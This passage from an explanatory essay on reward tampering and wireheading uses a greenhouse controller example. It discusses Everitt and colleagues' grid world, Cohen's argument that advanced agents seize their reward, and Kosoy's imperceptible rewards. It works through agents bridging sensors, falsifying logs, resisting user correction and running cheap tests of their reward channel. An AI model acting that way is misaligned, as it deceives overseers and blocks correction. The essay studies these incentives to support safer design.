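A specification could also be partly right. Suppose the controller's goal gives weight *w* to the reading and 1 − *w* to the soil. Bridging scores *w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), which is more than the 0.9 for watering only if *w* is above 8/9. If the controller could do both, it would score *w* + 0.9(1 − *w*), or 0.9 + 0.1*w*. This is better than watering alone for any positive *w*, if the controller has no further use for the probe. A small weight gives only a small incentive, and a slight drawback to bridging would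 outweigh it. Everitt and Hutter prove more generally that if corruption can change the utility of a state by at most ε, it can change the expected utility of an action by at most ε.

Designers can easily end up with the wrong match, because they often have only sense data to show what they mean. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, imagines teaching an AI the goal of curing cancer by showing it healthy patients. The AI sees pixels from a webcam and has to infer from them a goal about the real patients. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the task as pointing the agent at a hidden cause of its sense data. In its example, a person wants an apricot on a plate and presses a button when they see one. A real apricot, a convincing fake and control of the button can all produce the same signal, so the signal alone does not show which the agent should pursue.

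A correct match between a goal and the agent's model may not last if the model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers agents that upgrade or replace the model in which they define their goals. The old goal may have no clear meaning in the new model, and the agent cannot plan for it until this is resolved. For example, the controller's first model might have a single variable for moist soil, while a later one tracks water content at twenty depths. No single variable in the later model corresponds to "moist soil", but the model still includes the probe's reading, and a careless matching rule might match the goal to that instead.

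*Stable Pointers to Value II* discusses a system that learns its goal from labelled examples of situations in its model and relearns it from the same examples whenever the model changes. This keeps the goal accurate on those examples. But the goal of reaching "situations that people labelled as successes" will always fit the examples at least as well as the designer's intended goal.

### The experience machine

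In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a human version of the delusion box, a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. He asked whether they would plug in for life. He thought most of us would have good reason to refuse, because we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

Everitt and Hutter use the thought experiment to compare two kinds of agent. Their version of the machine offers "the most pleasant delusions" but makes its user useless to the real world. They say that an agent maximising reward would enter, but an agent maximising a utility function over states of the world would not. Given their own counterexample, the second claim holds only if the utility function does not depend on the agent's signals, which may be corrupted. An agent whose goal was to have the experience of helping its friends could also enter the machine.

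Someone can rationally refuse to enter the machine because they care about their friends, and not only about experiences of them, even though they have only ever known their friends through experience. They need experiences to find out how their friends are, but they can also predict that inside the machine they would have pleasant experiences of their friends while the real ones went without their help.

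The refusal depends on judging the machine by what the person cares about before entering it, because once inside they might be completely satisfied. Hibbard gives a similar reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. His model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, and he judges that future by his current values. An agent that judged the same future by the values it would have after becoming addicted might take the drug.

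## Which evaluator counts, and when

A machine judges the future by its present goal only if its designer built it that way. The greenhouse controller's evaluator is a program, stored in a file, that takes a description of the greenhouse and returns a high score if the soil is moist. Suppose the controller can edit the file so that the program returns 1 however dry the soil is. If the controller scores its plans with the current program, the edit does not improve a plan's score, because it does not moisten the soil. If the controller instead predicts what the program will output later and tries to make that output high, the edit is its best plan.

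### Following the arrows

Causal influence diagrams help people find incentives of this kind. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal definitions. Each variable is a node: a square for a decision the agent makes, a diamond for the score it maximises, a circle for anything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may directly affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so a variable that changes over time gets a new node at each step.

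The greenhouse needs one square, for the controller's action. One arrow runs from it to the soil, which watering makes moist, and another to the probe's contacts, which the metal strip joins. The soil and the contacts each have an arrow to the reading. If the goal is a "moist" reading, the last arrow runs from the reading to the score, and two routes lead from the action to the score:

- action → soil → reading → score
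- action → contacts → reading → score

If the goal is moist soil, the last arrow runs from the soil to the score. The contacts still affect the reading, but the reading doesn't affect the score, so the agent's action can change the score only by changing the soil.

An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a route like these, where every arrow points from the action towards the score. The controller whose goal is moist soil therefore has no incentive to bridge the contacts.

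The rule can show that an agent has no incentive to control a variable, but it cannot show that the agent has one. An arrow in the diagram means that one variable may depend on another, and the actual probabilities might make that dependence zero. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) proves a partial converse. If a path runs from a variable to the score once observations that cannot help the agent are removed, then some set of probabilities would make controlling that variable worthwhile, but the diagram cannot show whether the real probabilities do.

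To settle it, *Agent Incentives* uses a nested counterfactual, which changes one variable to what it would have been under a different action but keeps the agent's actual action. Suppose the controller bridges the contacts, so that the reading is certain to be "moist". If the contacts alone were as they would have been after watering, they would be clean. The soil would still be unwatered, so the probability of a "moist" reading would drop from 1 to 0.1. Bridging therefore raises this controller's score through its effect on the contacts. For the controller that waters to get moist soil, the same kind of change, from clean contacts to bridged ones, leaves the probability of success at 0.9.

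If the controller can water a second time after seeing the reading, the diagram gains a route from the contacts to the score, even when the goal is moist soil: contacts → reading → second action → later soil → score. A second rule covers routes like this one, which pass through the agent's own later actions. If every route from a variable to the score does so, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. The controller might clean the probe, but it has no reason to bridge it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* gives the example of a fitness tracker, where an agent would want to influence the step count and the tracker's firmware for information, and the user's physical activity for direct control.

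### Rocks and diamonds

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. A reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a reward. An agent tampers with the function if it changes the code or the output, or interferes with the feedback that people use to train or correct the function. It tampers with the input if it feeds the function false information but leaves the function itself unchanged. The same distinction applies to any program that computes whether an agent's goal is met.

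Their example of function tampering is a small grid world containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the reward for a rock and for a diamond in the goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. Each setting also has its own tile, and the agent flips the setting by stepping on it. The designers intend the agent neither to avoid the user's tile nor to change the settings itself.

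An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive does best by making both settings +1 and then collecting rocks and diamonds alike. This works because its actions can change the later reward function, which affects its later reward.

Everitt and colleagues call the first remedy current-RF (reward function) optimization and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite all of their own code. Let S*ₜ* be the state of the world at time *t* and Θ*ₜ* the agent's reward function at that time. An ordinary agent planning at time *k* tries to maximise the sum of R(S*ₜ*; Θ*ₜ*) over future steps. With the remedy, it tries to maximise the sum of R(S*ₜ*; Θ*ₖ*) instead, so it scores every future state with the function it has at time *k*. Switching to a function that gives every state the maximum reward then does not in itself raise the agent's score.

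A change to the agent's function could still matter indirectly, because the agent's later actions will follow whatever function it has by then. Those actions affect the later state, and so the score. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its function as it is. In the grid world, it gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the settings. It never seeks an easy score, but it also prevents the user from correcting a mistake, which Everitt and colleagues count as a form of tampering.

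The alternative is an agent that plans as if it will always use its current function. This agent has no reason to protect the function or change it. The direct route out of its corner crosses the user's tile, so the agent takes that route. The user then corrects the settings, and the agent gathers diamonds from then on.

These results depend on assumptions that a designer could easily miss. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other parties can read the agent's code, since the agent might then rewrite its function to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not later versions of itself. For the agent that foresees changes to its own behaviour, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from how the user reacts.

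Two other remedies let the agent plan for corrections. A direct learner treats what the user wants as a hidden fact that no action can change, and the user's instructions as evidence about it. A counterfactual learner uses the function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there.

| What the agent scores plans by | What it does among the rocks and diamonds |
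|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything |
| Its present function, foreseeing changes in its own behaviour | Avoids the user and the settings, and gathers rocks |
| Its present function, ignoring such changes | Crosses the user's tile and gathers diamonds |
| What the user wants, inferred from evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
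| The function it would have had under a harmless policy | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, and gathers them |

Both learners may still have an incentive to seek more information, sometimes in ways the user would dislike; Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The direct learner's designer must also specify how likely a user with each possible goal is to give each instruction. The learner can't learn these probabilities from experience because it never observes the intended reward. If they are badly specified, it may treat a genuine correction as uninformative. The table reports what optimal agents would do according to the analysis. Everitt and colleagues leave turning the remedies into practical algorithms and testing them to later work.

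### Rewriting one's own goal

An agent that is free to rewrite its goal might choose one that is easy to satisfy. Hibbard proved that an agent with a model-based goal would not do this. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent keeps its goal because a future in which it pursues a different one is no improvement by its present utility function.

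In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues drop the third assumption and compare three ways of scoring a future in which the agent has changed. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command instead of a move, and the command makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens on the board.

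A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, so it submits the command. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes its later behaviour will not change. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function and correctly predicts that after the command it would have no reason to play good moves.

The same comparison applies to the greenhouse controller. Suppose it waters once a day, each day's success is worth 0.9 times as much as the previous day's, and an unwatered bed is moist on one day in ten. Suppose also that a controller whose utility function always returns 1 never waters again. Watering every day is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 9.

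| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it with one that always returns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 |
| Realistic | 9 | 1 |

The ignorant controller is indifferent to the change, so it might make it by accident, or damage its own circuits. This danger doesn't appear under Hibbard's third assumption, that an agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, because the agent then makes no change when the values are equal. The 2016 paper proves the stronger result that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, even if it can rewrite itself in any way at any time and breaks ties arbitrarily.

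The realistic agent is the one that avoids the user in the rocks and diamonds grid world. If its designers wrote the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to improve with learning, it may modify itself to stop learning. The ignorant agent's indifference is a hazard in the 2016 paper, but it makes the corresponding agent in the grid world accept correction. A designer has to weigh the risk of accidental damage to the goal against the chance that the goal needs changing. If the first version of the goal is likely to contain mistakes, indifference seems like the better choice.

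### True function, false input

An agent can still feed false inputs to a function that it leaves intact. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that their theorem does not rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program to report wins. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, for instance, has no incentive to change its test, but it uses the delusion box to pass it.

In the grid world where the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, it sees only four tiles at a time. Its most rewarding plan is therefore to cover all four with fakes and walk to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies.

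The first approach is to base reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of behaviour, such as one step up, one step right, then stop, reliably does the task, then a function exists that rewards only that sequence. This proves that a safe reward function exists in such cases, but it is close to useless for engineering, as Everitt and colleagues recognise, because a designer who knew the right sequence could program it directly.

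The second remedy develops Hibbard's proposal and feeds the agent's belief state to the reward function. In the grid world, the agent sees the real diamonds before it adds any fakes, and it can clear its view later because trying to add a fifth fake removes all the fakes. Tracking where the real diamonds are therefore helps a model predict future observations, and the reward function can count the real diamonds represented in the belief state.

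The problem of timing returns when the predictive model is retrained. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first would reward the opposite behaviour under the second. The remedy is again for the agent to plan with its current model and ignore later changes to it. The agent then has no incentive to influence its later models, provided the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

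Two harder requirements remain. The reward function has to interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent could seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. The agent's observations also have to reveal progress on the task at least sometimes, since a belief state cannot contain information that the history lacks.

### The soil or the later estimate

"Scoring by beliefs" can mean two things, which can give different scores when the agent can alter its own memory. Suppose the greenhouse controller keeps a log of its actions and estimates the soil's state from the log and the probe. It can bridge the probe's contacts and change the log entry to "watered". An hour later, it will find "watered" in the log and "moist" on the probe. Since a clean probe never errs in this example, the controller will be certain that the soil is moist.

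| Plan | Present estimate that the soil will be moist | Average later estimate that the soil is moist |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bridge the contacts and keep the log | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bridge the contacts and falsify the log | 0.1 | 1 |

Two controllers have the same accurate model when they choose an action, and neither receives a reward. The one that scores the expected state of the soil waters the bed, while the one that scores its own later estimate of the soil bridges the sensor's contacts and falsifies the log. In the diagram, the second controller's score depends on the later estimate, so its action can affect the score by two routes: action → contacts → reading → later estimate → score, and action → log → later estimate → score. If the score depends on the soil instead, neither route reaches the score.

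An agent normally cannot expect to become more confident by interfering with its evidence, but this holds only if it keeps all the information it had. Here the controller has information about the bridging when it chooses, but not afterwards.

How well the trick works depends on how gullible the controller will be. Suppose it can only delete the entry, and that it will later take a gap in the log to mean that it bridged the contacts with probability *q* and watered with probability 1 − *q*. On reading "moist", its estimate will be

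(0.9 − 0.8*q*) / (0.9 + 0.1*q*).

This estimate is above 0.9, the average estimate after watering, only if *q* is below about 0.10. A controller that modeled its own behavior accurately would set *q* to 1, because it deletes entries only after bridging. The estimate would then be 0.1, and deleting the entry would gain nothing.

A designer shouldn't rely on that kind of self-knowledge. It is safer to score the predicted state of the soil when the controller chooses. If the design has to use later belief states, it is safer to compute them with the present model from everything the controller predicts it will do, including changing the log. Bridging then scores 0.1 regardless of what the log will show. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams already work this way, in that each belief state takes account of the action before it. A programmer who instead reads a confidence value from the running system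 later is implementing a different design.

### What is left over

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem arises when designers put the utility calculation in a box that sends the agent rewards. The agent predicts these rewards, and modifies or removes the box if that would increase them. Designers can solve this by having the agent use the current box to evaluate the futures it considers, including those in which it has tampered with the box. Demski compares the two designs to mentioning a word and using it. The first agent maximises whatever "the function in the utility module" turns out to be, while the second maximises the function itself.

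The hard problem arises when nobody can build the right evaluation function into the agent. If the agent is supposed to satisfy a person, its estimate of what would satisfy them depends on their behaviour, which it can manipulate. Demski shows that the problem can return even without a real person, using the example of an AI whose goal is whatever an ideal society would decide on reflection. The AI cannot simulate that society, so it reasons about what the society would decide. If the society would build a copy of the AI, and the copy could take over the society's deliberations, the AI may conclude that it can choose its own goal, and then choose an easy one.

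Tampering with the reward function's code corresponds to the easy problem, and tampering with feedback corresponds to the hard one. Input tampering doesn't fit neatly into either, but Demski divides it into similar easy and hard parts. A utility function computed from a model deals with the delusion boxes that the model represents correctly. The hard part is that nobody can supply a perfect model of the real world.

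Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, thinks that these remedies miss the real danger. One criticism is that reward-function tampering is a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model. An agent that already has the reward function doesn't need to learn a model of it. Without such a model, the agent can't represent the function as changeable, so it won't try to change it.

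Cohen's point is right about an agent that calls its reward function as a subroutine and never models the file that contains it. But that agent is already using its present function and ignoring later changes, which is the remedy. The ordinary agent in Everitt and colleagues' paper also plans with a model, and its model predicts the reward it will receive, so it has to learn about the program that computes the reward as part of the world. A capable agent may also model its own computer for other reasons, such as predicting its own later actions, and then it has an incentive to protect its function from correction. Cohen's point shows that the easy problem is easy to avoid, but it doesn't show that the problem isn't real.

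Cohen also objects that the remedy for input tampering works only in a known environment, so designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. Without one, Cohen expects that an agent with this remedy, which evaluates outcomes by its current reward function, would create other agents that gain power and supply it with whatever observations score highest.

The requirement is too strong if taken literally. Hibbard's agent learns its model from experience, and the belief-based remedy allows for environments that the designer does not know. Both depend on a correct link between the goal and the learned model, and the criticism is strong on this point. A designer who cannot write the model in advance does not know which of its internal variables will represent the soil, and examples of success may fit the probe's reading just as well as the soil's actual state.

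## Goals learned from feedback

Designers who cannot write a goal like moist soil into an agent's model often let the agent learn its goal from feedback, such as scores, corrections or examples of what people do. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this feedback is always ambiguous. When people give an agent a large reward to show that something satisfies them, the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". It may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

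### The box and the camera

Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This removes the usual worry that people might score the wrong thing. Developers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number in the image and gives it to the agent as its reward. The agent must learn how the world works, including how its own actions change the reward.

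Two hypotheses about the reward fit everything that has happened so far. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera captures. "Distal" means far from the agent, and "proximal" means close to it. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been the same, and more data of the same kind cannot favour either hypothesis. Other hypotheses equate the reward with a number elsewhere along the channel, such as the one that travels down the wire from the camera.

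An agent convinced of the distal hypothesis would try to improve the world, while one convinced of the proximal hypothesis would try to control what the camera sees. The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis.

Cohen says he knows of no clear way to turn an instruction such as "improve the world" into a program that selects actions as intended. Language models now act on written instructions, but they learned to do so partly from scores and human judgements, so the same ambiguity can arise during their training.

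Whether an agent would run the test depends on four assumptions. (Two more concern whether it could then seize control of its feedback and defeat anyone who tried to stop it.)

### What the argument assumes

The agent must be able to think of both hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as people at guessing how its environment works. An AI therapist, for example, would probably not outperform human therapists if it were worse at guessing what causes a patient's depression and what might relieve it. Cohen also imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts at each game to find out what raises the score.

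*Reward is not the optimization target* suggests the objection that if trained agents do not come to value reward, they have no reason to theorise about where it comes from. Cohen replies in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that this may be true of an agent that plays only chess, which could collect a lot of reward just by trying to win. But an agent that keeps meeting new tasks has to treat something it observes as evidence of what counts as success. It then has a reason to ask what produces that evidence, whether or not anyone calls the evidence a reward. This reply works for agents that learn their goals while acting, but it does not show how many trained systems do so.

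The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes judging when information is worth the effort of getting it. If it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards, it should not test them. It should run a test if the hypotheses are about equally plausible, the test takes little effort and the agent has a long future in which to use the result. Cohen thinks an agent could hardly be very competent without making such judgements well. But he does not treat the assumption as certain, because he has designed an idealised agent to break it. Agents whose training keeps them close to imitating people might also break it by accident.

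The next assumption is that the agent does not have a large inductive bias against the proximal hypothesis. An inductive bias is a tendency to favour some explanations over others before seeing any evidence. The agent need not prefer the proximal hypothesis, but must find it plausible enough to test.

Cohen's chess player does not meet this condition. For an agent that has only seen chessboards, "the world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a short description. The proximal alternative has to include Earth, a computer that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that records who won. The agent would dismiss this alternative and play to win. Even if it took the alternative seriously, it would have few ways to test it beyond moving its pawns in a pattern that sent a message to the people watching.

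An agent that works in the wider world has to know about computers and cameras anyway, and once its model contains them, the proximal hypothesis takes little extra description. Developers could keep their agents in small artificial worlds, and some of these are useful, such as the one Cohen mentions in which AlphaTensor searches for better ways to multiply matrices. But he expects very advanced agents to be better than people at spotting which small problems are worth solving, so developers would have little reason to confine them.

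He also compares ruling out the proximal hypothesis without evidence to dogmatism, which tends to make people less competent in general. This comparison is less convincing than the point about description length. People can be open-minded about facts and firm about what they value, and an agent might be too. An agent that refused to consider that its goal is a camera image could still understand cameras.

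The last of the four assumptions is that the agent can run a test that loses it little reward, whichever hypothesis is true. Cohen puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies this, since they would have to show that a brilliant agent could find no such test among all its possible actions. However, an agent that cares only about its next few rewards gives up a large share of them by experimenting, and an agent that has stopped learning cannot use the result. Cohen also says in the Hear This Idea interview that people would switch off an agent they caught seizing its reward, so an obvious test could lose the agent a lot of reward. But the agent may not need to experiment. If a plant label fell across the greenhouse probe and the controller's score followed the reading, the accident would give the controller the same evidence as a test.

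Cohen's essay estimates how likely each assumption is to fail for various shares of very advanced agents, if their developers don't try to avoid it. He deliberately leans towards optimism.

| Assumption | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| The agent thinks of hypotheses at least as well as people do | 10% chance that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty | 40% chance that it fails for at least 40% of agents |
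| It has no large bias against the proximal hypothesis | 25% chance that it fails for at least 35% of agents |
| A cheap test exists | 30% chance that it fails for at least 30% of agents |

These are personal judgements, not based on measurements. Even so, the argument's author thinks three of its assumptions could well fail for a large minority of agents.

### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose the greenhouse controller has to learn its goal from a score of 1 or 0 that a computer sends it at the end of each day. It tries to maximize its total score. So far, it has scored 1 whenever the soil was moist and the probe read "moist", and 0 otherwise. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the distal hypothesis, that the score depends on the soil, and 0.2 to the proximal hypothesis, that it depends on the reading.

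| Action | Expected score if the soil counts | Expected score if the reading counts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the bed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bridge the contacts | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 |

A controller that maximized only today's score would water the bed. But bridging the contacts for a day would also test whether the reading or the soil counts. Assume that one day is enough to find out. If the reading counts, the controller will bridge the contacts from then on and score 1 a day. If the soil counts, it will go back to watering and score 0.9 a day. Its expected score for each later day is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92.

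Over *N* days, testing first is worth 0.28 + 0.92(*N* − 1), and always watering is worth 0.9*N*. The difference is

0.02*N* − 0.64,

so the test is worthwhile if the controller has more than 32 days ahead of it. If the computer calculates the score from the probe, the test will favour the proximal hypothesis, and the controller will keep the contacts bridged.

(One day is not quite decisive. A score of 0 would rule out the proximal hypothesis, but a score of 1 might mean that the unwatered soil happened to be moist, which has a one in ten chance. A second day of bridging would make that explanation much less likely.)

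In general, the number of days must exceed eight times the odds in favour of the distal hypothesis, which here are 4 to 1. Suppose the controller, like Hibbard's agent, halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit in its description. Then each bit by which the proximal hypothesis is longer than the distal one doubles the number of days required.

| Extra bits in the proximal hypothesis | Its probability | Days needed to justify a test |
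|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 32 |
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | 8,192 (22 years) |
| 20 | About 1 in a million | 8,388,608 (23,000 years) |

The protection from a twenty-bit bias depends on how often feedback arrives. If scores arrived every second and a test took one second, the controller would need to look only 97 days ahead to overcome the bias.

There may also be a test that lowers the expected score less. If the controller can water the bed and bridge the contacts on the same day, it expects at least 0.9 under either hypothesis, so it loses nothing unless the gardener notices the metal and objects. It learns more slowly this way, because the hypotheses predict different scores only on the one day in ten when watering fails. Still, 22 perfect scores in a row would multiply the odds for the proximal hypothesis by about ten. This supports Cohen's view that it is risky to assume that every test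 would substantially lower the expected score.

### Why corrections do not settle it

One of the Hear This Idea interviewers suggests that the developers could cover the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replies that this changes only the proximal hypothesis. If the developers press a button to mark a reward as wrong, for example, the proximal hypothesis becomes "the reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". The proximal and distal hypotheses both still fit all the data.

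The amended hypothesis is slightly longer, so an agent that prefers short descriptions will find it slightly less likely. Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether developers could add enough complications to make an agent dismiss it. In the greenhouse, a correction that added five bits would multiply the number of days needed by 32. But repeating the same correction would add no bits, because a single exception covers every press of the button. The developers would have to keep inventing new kinds of correction.

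Replacing wrong scores instead of cancelling them leads to the same problem. If the gardener feels the soil each evening and corrects the score by hand, the proximal hypothesis becomes "the score is whatever the gardener finally enters". The gardener's entry may be harder to tamper with than a probe, but it is still a message about the soil.

How much an agent can learn from the paper test depends on how it uses its feedback. The test refutes a prediction about which number the agent will receive, which is decisive for an agent that aims to receive high numbers. Everitt and colleagues' direct learner, however, treats feedback only as evidence of what people want. It would know that it had put the paper there itself, so the resulting reward would be no evidence of what they want. The test would rule out neither hypothesis, and the agent's behaviour would depend on how plausible its designers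 had made each one at the start.

### An older problem about minds

Cohen took the terms "proximal" and "distal" from the problem of distal content in the philosophy of mind. According to causal theories, what a belief is about depends on what causes it. When you see a dog, the dog causes a pattern on your retina, and the pattern causes a belief. These theories have to explain why the belief is about the dog and not the pattern. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, trace the problem back at least to David Armstrong in 1968 and Fred Dretske in 1981.

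If we consider only probabilities, a belief that a dog is present seems to be about the retinal pattern rather than the dog. Once you know the retinal pattern, learning whether a dog is there does not change how probable the belief is. Similarly, if a computer calculates the greenhouse score from the probe's reading, the state of the soil makes no difference to the score once you know the reading. Roche and Sober examined eight theories that rely only on causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. None could both identify the dog, rather than the retinal pattern, as what the belief is about and allow for mistakes, such as taking a distant fox for a dog.

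Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* discusses answers that draw on biological function. Toads have brain cells that respond both to worms and to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, and evolution selected for both responses. Karen Neander argues that the cells represent the worm because the retinal pattern carries information about the worm, but not vice versa. Peter Schulte appeals to mechanisms that produce the same output from very different inputs, as when a tennis ball seems the same size near and far.

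Garson prefers a more general answer from Dretske. If an animal can detect a snake by sight or by sound, its "snake" state is not about the sight alone, because the sound produces it too. If the animal can also learn new signs of a snake, such as a smell, the state is not about "the sight or the sound" either, because the list of signs is not fixed. The signs have the snake in common, so the state is about the snake.

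A designer could use this idea by giving the greenhouse controller feedback through several independent channels, such as a probe, a scale under the bed and a camera on the leaves, and by adding new channels over time. "Moist soil" would remain a short explanation of all the feedback, while the proximal hypothesis would have to list every channel and would grow with each new one. This advantage would disappear if a computer combined the channels into one score before sending it, because "the score the computer sends" would also be a short explanation.

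The philosophical problem of what a mental state represents also differs from Cohen's. A controller could represent both the soil and the sensor reading accurately and still be uncertain which one it is supposed to improve.

### Learning a goal without rewards

The same ambiguity affects agents that never receive a reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches what people do, infers what they are trying to achieve, and then pursues it. A machine records the people's actions and passes them to the agent. On the distal hypothesis, people acted as they did because it would benefit them, while on the proximal hypothesis they did so to get human-like actions entered into the machine. An agent that believed the proximal hypothesis would take over the machine to make sure that such entries continued. Cohen grants that an agent may be more likely to dismiss this hypothesis from the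 outset than the corresponding one about rewards.

Other kinds of evidence have the same weakness. A voice assistant that treats the words "perfect, that's great" as a sign of success might try to control what its microphone picks up. Developers might instead ask people to judge records of what an agent could have done and seen. But people can judge only what a record contains, so the agent may learn that a good outcome is one that looks good in the record.

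The tests Cohen describes require an agent that is still learning its goal when it acts. Designers usually have an agent learn its reward function before optimising for it, but *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, studies agents that do both at once. Such an agent may be able to influence the evidence it will later learn from.

The argument does not apply if designers supply both the goal and the model of the world in advance. A chess program that starts with the rules and a definition of winning does not need feedback to learn its goal. Hibbard's agent is an intermediate case because it learns its model but not its goal. It might match the goal to the wrong part of its model, but if nothing it observes later counts as evidence about the goal, it has no reason to run experiments to learn what the goal is.

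An agent may also have learned its goal from feedback that has since stopped. Cohen's essay considers an agent that knows it will receive no more rewards and tries to maximise what it would have received. It cannot test whether those rewards would depend on the state of the world or on the number its camera sees, so it does best to maximise the average of the rewards under the two hypotheses, weighted by how likely each is. A capable enough agent could nearly satisfy both by fixing a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera and also improving the world.

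For the greenhouse controller, averaging the two hypotheses amounts to a goal with weight 0.2 on the reading and 0.8 on the soil. The controller then does best to water the bed and bridge the contacts, if it can do both and has no further use for the probe. So an agent can have an incentive to tamper at run time even though it no longer receives reward, because it is still unsure what its past rewards were for. In this case the incentive is small, and the soil still gets its water. Cohen expects few developers to stop their agents from learning without a good reason, because continued learning makes agents more capable.

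### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

An agent can also have a settled goal but rarely observe whether it has achieved it. Kosoy asks in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* when such an agent can learn to achieve its goal. One example is a donor in Dominica who gives money to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa and will probably never see the result.

Some goals of this kind are impossible to learn. In one of Kosoy's examples, two states of the world bring different rewards but look the same whatever the agent does. The agent has two hypotheses about its environment, each with a different best action, and it can't find out which is true by any experiment. Kosoy compares this to valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence would make no difference to how the world behaves.

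Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to "instrumental states". Two situations are the same instrumental state if every way of acting would lead to the same observations with the same probabilities. The reward function must be continuous, and a random mixture of two states must be worth the corresponding average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that every reward function of this kind has the form

R(*θ*) = E[*f*(*h*) | *θ*, *π*].

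Here *θ* is the instrumental state, *π* is an experiment that is certain to end, *h* is the record of what happens during it, and *f* gives the record a bounded score. So the agent can always run an experiment whose score equals, on average, the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

The experiment may interfere with the agent's goal. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips and has access to a closed box. Levers on the outside control mechanical arms inside, which can shape scrap metal into paperclips, while mice run around causing damage. The agent can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the arms move chaotically and ruin the metal. It can open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, but it has to leave the paperclips hidden most of the time if it is to make them and keep them.

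Kosoy also proves a limit on regret, the amount an agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start. The agent in the proof alternates between ordinary activity and experiments that estimate the reward. The result covers environments without irreversible mistakes, where the agent can see which state it is in but may not know what that state is worth. Kosoy gives the example of a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold but has to weigh some to learn which metal is heavier.

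The agent with the box learns only through its observations, yet it does best by keeping the shutter closed, which prevents it from observing the thing it values. In Kosoy's theory, however, the reward function is given, so the agent never has to choose between a distal and a proximal hypothesis. A badly chosen reward function can still reward tampering.

Suppose the greenhouse controller's reward is the expected result of reading the probe. Bridging the contacts then produces a state with a higher reward. If the reward is instead the expected result of removing any metal from the contacts and then reading the probe, bridging gains nothing. But if no experiment could ever reveal the controller's tampering, the controller would be in the same instrumental state as if the soil were moist, so the reward would have to be the same. Kosoy also allows rewards that depend on the agent's history,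 which could distinguish the two cases as long as the controller remembered what it had done.

### Interfering with what a person sees

An assistant might also alter what a person observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals sometimes has reason to do this.

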